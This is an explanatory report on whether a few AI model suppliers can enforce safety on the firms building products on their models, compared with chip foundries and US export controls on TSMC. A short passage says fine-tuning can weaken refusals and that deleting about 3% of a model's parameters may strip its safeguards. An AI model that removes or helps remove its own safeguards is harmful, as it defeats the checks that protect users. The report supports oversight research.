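# Safety oversight in an AI industry of a few model foundries and many integrators

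## What is a foundry, and which AI companies resemble one?

A chip foundry manufactures computer chips to other firms' designs. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Many of its customers are fabless designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, which design and sell chips but own no chip factory, or "fab". An integrated manufacturer both designs and makes chips, as Intel traditionally did.

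Artificial intelligence has developed a similar division of labour. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the strongest general-purpose models, and many other firms build products on them. If almost everyone buys from the same few suppliers, those suppliers might be able to hold everyone to safety rules. But they might also sell a powerful component and leave the difficult safety problems to small firms that regulators don't know about. Chips are a useful comparison because governments have already tried to enforce rules through chip foundries.

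### How design and manufacture came apart

In the mid-1970s, a chip designer generally had to work for a company with a factory. Lynn Conway, who was then a computer architect at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, recalls in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* that an engineer inside a chip company could slip a prototype into a regular production run, while an outsider had almost no chance of getting one made. She compares this to a world in which only writers employed by the printing plant can publish. Her collaborator Carver Mead, a Caltech professor, sometimes talked a factory into helping, but the team then had to follow that factory's layout rules and paperwork and wait many months for the result.

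Layout rules set how narrow a chip's wires may be and how close together they may lie. Each new manufacturing process had its own rules, which often ran to 40 pages or more. They were given as lengths, so a layout drawn for one process had to be redrawn for the next. In early 1977 Conway restated the rules as multiples of a single length, λ (lambda), defined as half the largest of the minimum widths, gaps, extensions and overlaps that a process could manage. Wires in the metal layer, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide, which is 9 microns when λ is 3 microns. If a better process reduces λ to 1 micron, the designer can shrink the same drawing to a third of its size without breaking the rules. Conway's rules filled two pages, and she credits them with "a clean separation between chip design and fabrication".

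A common file format helped in a similar way. Connecting ten design tools directly to ten mask specifications would take a hundred translation programs, but a shared intermediate format would reduce that to twenty. Mead and Conway published their textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, in 1980 (VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, means packing very many transistors onto one chip). According to Dynamic Subspace's *Lynn Conway, the VLSI Revolution, and Hacking Pedagogy* (2024), the method let engineering and computer science students do work previously done by physicists and the chip industry.

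These new designers still needed someone to make their chips. Some integrated manufacturers sold spare factory time to outsiders as a side business, and a handful of fabless companies already relied on it. But *Morris Chang is the father of the semiconductor foundry industry* points out that these manufacturers were competitors as well as suppliers. A young company had to give its designs to a rival and then wait while the rival made its own products first.

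Morris Chang built TSMC to address that problem. He had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, including six running its semiconductor business, as he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007). In 1985 he moved to Taiwan to lead a research institute, and a government official, Li Kwoh-ting, asked him to turn the state's chip research into a business. TSMC opened on 21 February 1987. Hutcheson (2017), in *TSMC Founded*, says the company was based on a strict principle of never competing with a customer. TSMC would sell no chips of its own, so it had no reason to copy a customer's design or delay its orders. Twenty years later, a speaker at the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007) put the fabless industry's yearly revenue at $50 billion.

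Cost, like trust, favored foundries. A chip factory has to run nearly full to pay for itself, and each generation of chips has needed a more expensive factory. The price passed a billion dollars long ago. A designer with one or two products cannot fill such a factory, but a foundry can by pooling the orders of many designers. This arrangement opened chip design to small firms but left advanced manufacturing to very few. Advanced manufacturing thus became a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that conditions set there reach most of the firms downstream.

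### What a foundry knows about a chip

The designer hands over a layout, a set of geometric patterns, one for each layer of the chip. A mask maker turns the patterns into masks, which work like stencils, and the foundry uses them to print the layers onto a silicon wafer. The foundry knows the shape of everything on the chip, the number of wafers ordered and the name of the customer, and it can work out a fair amount from that. For example, in the process Conway used, a transistor forms wherever a path on one particular layer crosses a path on another, so anyone with the layout can count the transistors.

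A foundry may not know what its chips will be used for. The same processor can go into a hospital scanner or a weapons laboratory, the designer may sell it through distributors the foundry never hears of, and the customer may be a front for somebody else. One remedy is a know-your-customer check, in which a supplier looks into who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. The US government's Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 goes further by putting the burden of proof on the foundry. It presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the foundry can show otherwise.

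### One AI product, from model to user

Suppose a company of ten people sells landlords a tool that answers tenants' messages about repairs. The company is an integrator, a firm that builds a product or service on a model trained by another company, with or without modifying the model. The model comes from a model foundry, a company that trains general-purpose AI models and supplies them to firms that build products on them.

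A tenant writes that the boiler smells of gas. The integrator's software adds its standing instructions (be polite, offer an appointment) and the boiler's service record to the message, then sends it all through an application programming interface (API), which here means the channel for sending requests to a model run on someone else's computers. Those computers may belong to the model foundry or to a cloud host, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs models in its data centres for a fee. The model's reply comes back through the API, and the integrator's software shows it to the tenant and perhaps books an engineer.

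The integrator has also accepted a usage policy, the contract terms that set out what a model foundry's models may be used for and what integrators must do. A model foundry that runs the model itself can technically read the tenant's message, the instructions and the reply. It cannot tell from them whether the engineer ever came, or whether anyone at the ten-person company tested the tool on a reported gas leak before selling it. If the reply offers an appointment next Tuesday when it should tell the tenant to leave the house, the cause could be the model, the instructions or a lack of testing.

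The comparison with chips is inexact in one respect. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips to Nvidia's own design, and nobody else can order them. The repair company rents the same finished model as its competitors, so it is more like a phone maker that buys a ready-made processor.

Some people would therefore keep the word "foundry" for a different business. In *Towards Dedicated Model Foundries*, an investment thesis written for a venture fund, Fox and Barabander propose companies that would train a model on a customer's private data, license it to that customer alone and stay out of the customer's market. They name Applied Compute, Thinking Machines and Prime Intellect as firms that already do something like this with open-weight models, whose trained parameters users can download and run without the developer's involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell coding tools that compete with Cursor,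 the kind of customer they supply. Fox and Barabander do not know whether pooled orders could ever cover the billions that the leading laboratories spend, or whether this sort of training can be standardised as chip design was. The second doubt is serious for the analogy, because the separation of chip design from manufacture owed much to a common set of rules.

Below, "model foundry" means a laboratory that supplies its own models, and "training service" means a company that trains models for customers to own. The distinction matters for safety mostly after the sale. A laboratory that rents out a model can later change its terms or cut off a customer, but a training service has to set any conditions before it hands over the parameters, much as a chip foundry has to set them before shipping.

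The big laboratories can compete with the integrators they supply, so they look more like the integrated manufacturers that sold spare capacity before 1987 than like TSMC, which does not compete with its customers. This complicates oversight, because an integrator that opens its product to a supplier's safety check may be showing its plans to a competitor, and a supplier that cuts off an integrator may have commercial reasons as well as safety reasons.

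### Three tests of leverage

Oversight leverage is the power to make other firms behave more safely by setting conditions on something they need. Legal scholars studied this idea long before AI. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should punish people who did not commit a wrong but could have disrupted it by withholding their cooperation, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. It sets four conditions, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes. Two concern the need for a legal duty. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoer, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to step in. The other two concern the gatekeeper's power. It must be able to prevent misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers", and the law must be able to induce it to detect misconduct at reasonable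 cost.

Kraakman also distinguished the roles a gatekeeper can play. A bouncer turns people away on a simple check, a chaperone watches over a client through a long relationship, and a whistleblower reports to the authorities. A chip foundry that checks customers' names against a list is a bouncer. A company that runs a model for an integrator every day could be a chaperone, which is more useful but much more expensive. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes a later form of gatekeeping, in which regulators require large firms to write inspection rights into their contracts and to punish partners who break the rules.

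Political scientists developed similar ideas by studying states. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that financial and communication networks tend to develop a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where many others already have. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect"). A state can have one power without the other. In their account, the United States and its allies could do both with international bank messaging, but on the internet the United States could obtain information from the hubs and had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, words the definition more broadly, to cover any "actor" in such a position. A model foundry fits that wording, though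 it lacks a state's power to make its competitors adopt the same rules.

From this work one can draw three tests for any supplier that people hope will enforce safety:

- **Coverage:** how much of the market do the suppliers that apply the rule serve?
- **Visibility:** how much can they see of their customers' products?
- **Effective refusal:** if they refuse a customer, does that stop the customer?

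Coverage depends on market structure. Farrell and Newman themselves expect hubs to have little power in commodity markets with many suppliers. Refusing to supply a customer is less effective when the customer can get a substitute elsewhere. File sharing is an example of how badly refusal can fail. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software. Zittrain notes that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread and use of such software, and that the newest programs often had no central service to shut down.

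A weak result on one test is hard to make up on the others. In an invented example, suppliers that apply a rule serve 80% of integrators, they notice half of the violations among those customers, and refusal stops half of the offenders they catch. If violations are spread evenly, the rule stops 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of them. Extending the rule to every supplier would raise that only to 25%. In practice the share would probably be lower, since a firm that means to break the rule will look for the supplier that checks least.

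### How a model differs from a chip

Four differences decide how far the lessons of chip foundries carry over, and they depend on who holds the model.

| | Chip | Model run by its foundry | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Takes the design and an advanced factory | Takes theft of the parameters, or imitation | Anyone with the file can do it |
| Remote updates | The foundry cannot alter a chip it has shipped | The foundry can change or withdraw the model for all users | Only users who install a new version get it |
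| Observation in use | The foundry sees nothing | The foundry can log requests and replies | The developer sees nothing |
| Adaptation after delivery | The circuits stay as they are; software varies | Integrators adapt it as far as the foundry allows | Users can retrain it as they like |

Remote updates let a model foundry correct a fault in a product already on sale, and remote observation lets it notice misuse that no check at the start of the contract would have revealed. TSMC never had either power. A model foundry has them only while it keeps the model's parameters to itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains the parameters can bypass the safeguards further down the chain and redeploy the model freely. The European Union's AI Act accordingly requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect them against theft. A competitor can also partially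 copy a model without stealing it, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Adaptation weakens control even when nothing leaks. Its main form is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour. An integrator might fine-tune a model on thousands of old repair requests to teach it the trade's vocabulary, and the same training can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports that safeguards become easier to remove as the developer of a closed model offers customers more ways to customise it. Someone who holds a model's parameters may be able to remove its safeguards by deleting just 3% of them, without retraining.

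## How dependent are AI products on a few model suppliers?

Three companies receive about 95% of what businesses spend on model APIs. Anthropic had 55% of that spending in September 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, or 88% in all. Other surveys rank the companies differently, but the same few are consistently near the top.

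### How good are the figures?

Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so its ranking should be read with some care. Its main data come from a survey that the polling company Morning Consult ran from 8 to 26 September. As 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports, the 400 respondents were US business decision-makers responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending. That is only about 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo estimates businesses spend each year on deploying AI. Spending is also very uneven. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) notes that the average company spent about 2.5 times what it had planned and the median company about 1.2 times, because a small group of heavy users drives the totals. If the survey missed a handful of those users, the shares could change considerably.

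*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a somewhat older survey of 100 executives at large companies by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. Some of the difference from the newer survey is probably real change, since the older one also found Anthropic gaining fastest. But each survey was published by an investor in the company it ranked first.

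Payment records don't rely on people to report what they spend. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses records from Ramp, which handles business spending. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. The sample covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as a customer if it made any payment during the month, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). A firm with one chatbot subscription therefore counts as much as a firm that spends millions, and the records may miss models that a business buys through its cloud host.

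Many businesses use more than one supplier. In Ramp's October figures, 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI product. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, paid both.

A company can use a supplier without depending on it. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey about the platforms on which companies build agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Of the 75 companies that had OpenAI's platform somewhere in their systems, 52 called it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's. Among the 162 companies that named a main platform, OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%, almost the reverse of Menlo's order. However, a platform is the software that directs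 an agent, and a company may choose it separately from the underlying model.

Counting usage changes the picture again. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers a service that gives developers access to models from dozens of laboratories through a single API. In late November, open-weight models accounted for 78% of the service's tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, and they do switch. On 30 November, Google's models drew more spending there than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

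### Setting the laboratories beside TSMC

The figures for chip foundries are much firmer because TSMC publishes its revenue, so analysts don't have to ask its customers. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of global foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). Counterpoint Research's separate series, *Global semiconductor foundry market share*, puts it at 72% at the end of 2025, up from 66% in the third quarter of 2024.

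Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a market with one very large firm and many small ones scores high. The table shows the index calculated from TrendForce's figures for foundry market share and Menlo's for shares of API spending.

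| Chip foundry | Share | Share squared | Model supplier | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 72.5% | 5,256 | Anthropic | 55% | 3,025 |
| Samsung | 5.9% | 35 | OpenAI | 31% | 961 |
| SMIC | 5.4% | 29 | Google | 9% | 81 |
| UMC | 3.9% | 15 | All others | 5% | 0 to 25 |
| GlobalFoundries | 3.2% | 10 | | | |
| All others | 9.1% | about 10 | | | |
| **Index** | | **about 5,350** | | | **about 4,070 to 4,090** |

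The calculation uses individual shares for the remaining foundries, such as the 2.3% that Focus Taiwan reports for Hua Hong. It gives a range for the remaining model suppliers, because 5% adds anywhere from almost nothing, if many firms split it, to 25, if one firm holds it all.

Both markets are very concentrated. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The foundry score is equivalent to a market split among about 1.9 equal firms, and the API score to one split among about 2.5. Menlo's shares for 2025 give an index of only 2,770 to 2,914, so most of the resemblance to the foundry market is recent. The resemblance doesn't depend on Menlo's ranking, though. If OpenAI has 56% of spending, as in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, its share alone adds 3,136 to the index.

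The two scores are less comparable than they look. TrendForce covers every kind of foundry chip worldwide, including old and simple ones. Menlo's survey covered only American businesses and left out consumers and most of the Chinese market.

The index also leaves out how hard it is to change supplier. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, point out that Samsung's most advanced process cannot replace TSMC's, because the two companies manufacture differently. A new foundry takes five years and more than $20 billion to build, so a chip designer that TSMC turns away may have no other supplier for years. An integrator that loses access to Anthropic's models can often switch to OpenAI's, and in many cases already has an OpenAI account. A product tuned to one model needs retesting on another, but this usually costs much less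 than redesigning a chip.

So the laboratories do well on the test of coverage only as a group. If all three applied the same safety rule, it would reach about 95% of API spending. If Anthropic applied a rule alone, it would reach 55% at first, and less once customers who disliked it had switched suppliers.

Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. A laboratory could therefore examine the customers that account for most of its sales without examining most of its customers, including, for example, a ten-person company that answers tenants' messages about gas leaks.

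### What the leading agents rest on

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, counts products instead of dollars. The researchers picked 30 agents that could act with substantial autonomy, had attracted wide public interest or were commercially important, and were available to ordinary users as finished products. They gathered what the makers had published and wrote to them for more. Nearly all the agents depended on one of three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

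The makers disclosed little about safety. For 25 of the 30 agents, they had published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Companies may test without publishing, and 30 prominent agents are a poor guide to the thousands of obscure ones. But the pattern matters for oversight because published safety evidence is mostly about the models, and integrators add their own instructions, tools and permissions. Buyers usually can't find published evidence on whether the finished agent is safe.

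### Suppliers that compete with their customers

The leading laboratories' own coding agents and assistants have quickly become a large part of the market. Menlo estimates that businesses' yearly spending on the laboratories' coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion between 2025 and 2026, while spending on all other coding products rose 2.9-fold, to $10 billion. The laboratories' share of the coding market went from less than a quarter to about 70% in that year. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) also puts the top two companies' share at 70%, with one of them holding more than half the market.

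Assistants show a similar pattern. Menlo values the business market for chatbots and assistants at $25 billion, and the share held by firms other than the laboratories at $9.5 billion. If the two figures use the same definition, the laboratories' own assistants bring in about $15.5 billion. Adding the laboratories' coding revenue brings the total to $39.5 billion, about half of the $77.3 billion that businesses spend on all AI applications.

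A laboratory that sells its own agent makes both the component and the finished product, as an integrated manufacturer does, and this makes the agent simpler to oversee. Anthropic trains the model inside its coding agent, Claude Code, writes the agent's standing instructions, and decides which actions need the user's approval. If the agent deletes a customer's files, nobody has to work out whether the supplier or the integrator was at fault. A regulator interested in coding agents could reach most of the market through two companies it already knows. Each company could see its whole product and change any part of it, which no chip foundry can do for the phones and servers that contain its chips.

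Integrators' products are harder to oversee because a safety review could give a competing laboratory records of how people use a product and where it fails. Fox and Barabander cite a related argument by Brendan Foody, the founder of Mercor, which supplies laboratories with experts to help train models. Foody expects that no Fortune 500 company will give its business data to a competitor, because the data are a large part of its advantage. Contracts already limit what laboratories may do with customers' data, but an integrator still has to trust that a safety team that reads its logs won't share them with the laboratory's product team.

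A laboratory that sells its own products might also exempt them from the rules it sets for integrators. Suppose it required every coding agent built on its model to ask before deleting files. The rule might be sensible, but integrators would want to know whether the laboratory's own agent had to follow it, and how outsiders could check. An independent inspector could answer more convincingly than the laboratory could. TSMC doesn't have this problem because it has no products of its own to favour over its customers' products.

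An integrator that distrusts its supplier has a reason to switch to another model, and the supplier may then be unable to see what the integrator's product does. The coding company Cursor, for example, has built on a Chinese open-weight model, according to 观察者网, citing Menlo's report. Integrators may have reasons other than competition for such a move, and Menlo mentions lower costs, greater control and less reliance on the leading laboratories.

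Buying a model through a cloud host does not necessarily avoid the conflict. Pirrone and colleagues put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.8 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion. These cloud companies also supply the laboratories with computing power and compete in the markets for finished applications. An integrator may therefore be competing with a company that has invested in its model supplier and provides that supplier's computing power.

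### Does concentration discourage investment by integrators?

The economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that concentrated control of models may weaken the incentive to innovate in the industries that use them. They start from a 1986 theory by David Teece about who profits from an invention. In Teece's theory, this depends on whether the inventor can keep rivals from using the same knowledge, and whether a newcomer also needs "complementary assets", the specialised equipment and capabilities that established firms own.

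Azoulay and colleagues think complementary assets will keep new model developers out, and that secrecy and patents won't do so for long. These assets include computing power, the means to run models for many users, private training data and the information that users generate. They also count safety and governance procedures among these assets, which means good safety practice can itself become an advantage that small entrants struggle to match. They conclude that most newcomers will build applications on other companies' models, much as mobile app developers sell through another company's app store.

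That position could discourage investment. In an invented example, the repair company can spend $1 million on making its tool better at recognising emergencies, and it expects to earn $1.5 million from the improvement. After the company spends the money, the supplier raises its API price and takes half of that income, so the company is left with $750,000 and loses $250,000 overall. If the company foresees this, it will not invest, even though the improvement is worth more than it costs. A supplier that copies the feature into its own assistant can have the same effect. The argument applies to spending on safety as well as on new features, since this improvement might save a tenant's life.

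The evidence so far only partly supports this argument. Suppliers are not forcing higher prices on integrators. OpenRouter reports that the average price of a token on its service fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026. A more realistic threat is that suppliers will copy integrators' products, as the laboratories' move into coding shows, although the other coding firms nearly tripled their sales in the same year. That growth does not settle whether copying harms integrators, because nobody knows how much those firms would have invested if their suppliers had stayed out of the market.

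Kharazian expects SpaceXAI's growth to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Continued competition among suppliers would protect integrators' investments, but it would also make it harder for the laboratories to enforce safety rules, because customers could switch suppliers to avoid those rules as well as price rises.

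## What happened when the United States made chip foundries check their customers?

American export law applies to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because they use American chipmaking machines. Since 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has used that power to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and over time it has made the foundries do more of the checking. The 2020 controls cut off Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, within months. Four years later, a Huawei processor was found to contain TSMC silicon that a little-known company had apparently ordered.

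### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Export controls ordinarily cover goods that leave the United States and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts. According to BIS (2025), the foreign direct product rule extends them to foreign goods that are the "direct product" of certain US technology or software. It also covers goods made in a plant if the plant, or a major component of it, is a direct product of that technology.

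Suppose TSMC processes a wafer in Taiwan with an etching machine from Applied Materials, a Californian company. The machine is a major component of the plant and a direct product of US technology, so the chip can fall under US law even if it has no American parts. If it does, TSMC needs a US licence to send the chip to a restricted buyer in Shenzhen, as a seller in California would.

TSMC can't easily escape the rule by buying other machines because, according to BIS, making advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools. Samsung depends on them too, so a customer that TSMC turns away can't simply move to Samsung. A government rule of this kind therefore covers much more than a foundry's own policy could.

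Huawei was the first large test. In May 2019 BIS put the company on its Entity List, which names organisations that can't be sent US-controlled goods without a licence. TSMC kept making Huawei's chips because they had too little American content for the ordinary rule to apply. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips designed by Huawei and its design arm, HiSilicon. TSMC stopped taking their orders and ended shipments by mid-September, giving up a customer that had provided about 14% of its 2019 revenue. In August BIS widened the rule to stop Huawei from buying other designers' chips instead.

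The effect on Huawei was severe. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, though part of the drop came from the sale of its budget phone brand, Honor. Huawei did not bring out another phone with a newly made advanced processor of its own until August 2023, when it released the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made the processor on a 7-nanometre process. (Such numbers are names for generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer process that packs in more transistors.)

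In Kraakman's terms, TSMC only had to act as a bouncer, because it knew Huawei well and BIS had told it to refuse Huawei's designs. A Huawei order placed under another name was harder to deal with.

### The Sophgo order

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer with links to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. Few people outside the industry had heard of Sophgo before October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor for data centres. The processor contained a die made by TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a circuit, and a finished processor may hold several in one package.

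TechInsights reported its finding to TSMC, which told the US government. Reuters then reported that the die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, and that TSMC had stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

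In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated the number of dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so these would be enough for about 1 million to 1.5 million processors, before any losses in assembly.

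Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. The law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions. If $1 billion were the maximum penalty, the sales would have been worth $500 million, or about $170 per die using Heim's estimate of the number of dies. That is a plausible price for a large 7-nanometre die, so the figures are consistent. The investigation was still open, however, and BIS had not imposed a fine. TSMC said that it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

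TSMC missed an order of this size even though it had the complete layout. BIS points out that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and that it is difficult to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway. Since October 2023 BIS had told foundries to treat a chip as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor. A customer could order a die with slightly fewer transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. BIS also concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were fast enough to need a licence, so its warning sign had been too lax.

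Heim thought TSMC should have refused the order regardless, because it was making an AI chip for a company based in China and could see the risk that the chip would go to a firm such as Huawei. This criticism seems fair, since TSMC could have asked why a small designer wanted millions of large AI dies even without evidence of a link to Huawei. But the orders were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which gave TSMC a commercial reason not to ask. An outside laboratory made the discovery by opening a finished product, a part of the supply chain that a foundry doesn't see.

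### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

BIS published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025, and foundries had to comply from 31 January. Before then, a foundry could generally accept a customer's description of a chip unless something looked suspicious. The rule presumes that any "applicable advanced logic" chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. This category covers processors and similar chips that are made on a 16/14-nanometre process or below, or that have transistors that are not flat. Unless the foundry can overcome the presumption, it needs a licence wherever the law restricts AI chips.

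The underlying controls are based on chip performance, but the new rule relies on who designed the chip, who packaged it and roughly how many transistors the package holds. BIS chose these facts because someone trustworthy can check them. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can get the transistor count from the packaging company.

The transistor count is approximated by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results for all the dies in the package. The foundry doesn't need to read the design.

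| Way to overcome the presumption | Whose word counts | Main conditions in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | A designer that the US government has vetted | The designer is on BIS's list, which began with 33 companies |
| Authorised designer | A designer that the foundry vets and reports on | Headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, and no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country |
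| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry | Packaging outside the embargoed countries and Macau; fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| Packaging by an approved firm | The packaging firm | The firm is on BIS's list, which began with 24 companies; fewer than 30 billion transistors |

The list of approved designers included Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, and Taiwan's MediaTek. To join, a company must give BIS details of its ownership and record-keeping, and a committee of several government agencies reviews its history with export controls. Companies headquartered in China can't join because BIS feared they would come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

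Authorised status was meant to be temporary, for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. Under the original rule, any designer that met the conditions in the table had the status until 13 April 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that from then on, a designer would keep it only for 180 days after applying for approval.

The foundry has to fill in a vetting form for each authorised designer, recording whether the company is legitimate and whether its name matches any on the government's screening lists. It also records common signs of diversion, such as a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder, or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. If it can't explain a match or a warning sign, it must investigate before going ahead. Every quarter it sends BIS the forms, with the designer's name and address and the types and quantities of chips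 sold. The first reports were due by 31 May 2025.

BIS gave foundries this job because a few of them could report on many more designers and packagers. It also limited the burden on ordinary trade, since designers in Taiwan and the allied countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue.

### One order under the rule

An invented company in Shanghai designs chips for car dashboards. In the summer of 2025 it asks TSMC to make 200,000 of them on a 7-nanometre process. Because the process is below 16 nanometres, TSMC must presume that the chip is an AI chip for a data centre, which would need a licence to go to China. The designer can't vouch for the chip, because a company with headquarters in China can't be approved or authorised.

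TSMC can still package the chip in Taiwan and calculate the number of transistors. If the process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre and the die measures 100 square millimetres, the chip has 9 billion. That is well below 30 billion, so TSMC can attest to the figure and ship the chips without a licence. An approved packaging firm could do the same.

Now suppose the company asks for bare dies, which a firm in Shanghai will package. That firm isn't on BIS's list, and TSMC can't know what it will put into the package. Four of the dies together would have 36 billion transistors. So the presumption stands, and TSMC needs a licence even if the chips are going into cars.

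The rule fits the Sophgo case well. Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorised designer, and dies bound for a Huawei processor could hardly have gone through TSMC's own packaging or an honest approved packager. The name of the final customer wouldn't have mattered, which is an improvement on the 2020 Huawei controls, because those depended on somebody knowing that Huawei was involved.

But a designer could still stay under the limit on purpose. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the method that worried Washington: Chinese investors set up a company in South-East Asia, divide the transistors among several chips so that each falls below the limit, and have Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. Linking small chips outside the package is generally slower than putting them together inside it, but a customer with enough money could still build useful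 AI hardware from chips that had each passed the test.

### Objections from industry, and a confused year

The presumption covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI. In *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, Morales (2026) notes that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are a decade old and that makers of phones, televisions and cars use them. Ordinary chips are also gaining transistors. Apple's M4, which goes into tablets and laptops, has about 28 billion, just under the original limit. The limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Apple needn't worry about exceeding it because it is an approved designer, but a small designer's ordinary chips may still outgrow it.

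Small companies have a stronger complaint. According to 이, they were the main users of the two packaging routes because they had not obtained approved status. A large designer can have lawyers prepare an application and wait for several agencies to review it. A start-up with one product may lose the customer over a delay of a few months. A small designer with authorised status also has to give the foundry sales information that goes on to a foreign government.

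Approval was slow enough that BIS postponed its April 2026 deadline with six days left. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more applications and requests for advice, but only 20 more approved designers.

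It was also unclear how much of the rule still had effect. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule worked together with a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had created days earlier in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader plan for rationing AI chips among countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry still had to presume that a chip was controlled, but it was less clear whether it needed a licence to send that chip to a country such as Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that doubts persisted about parts of the abandoned rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into law.

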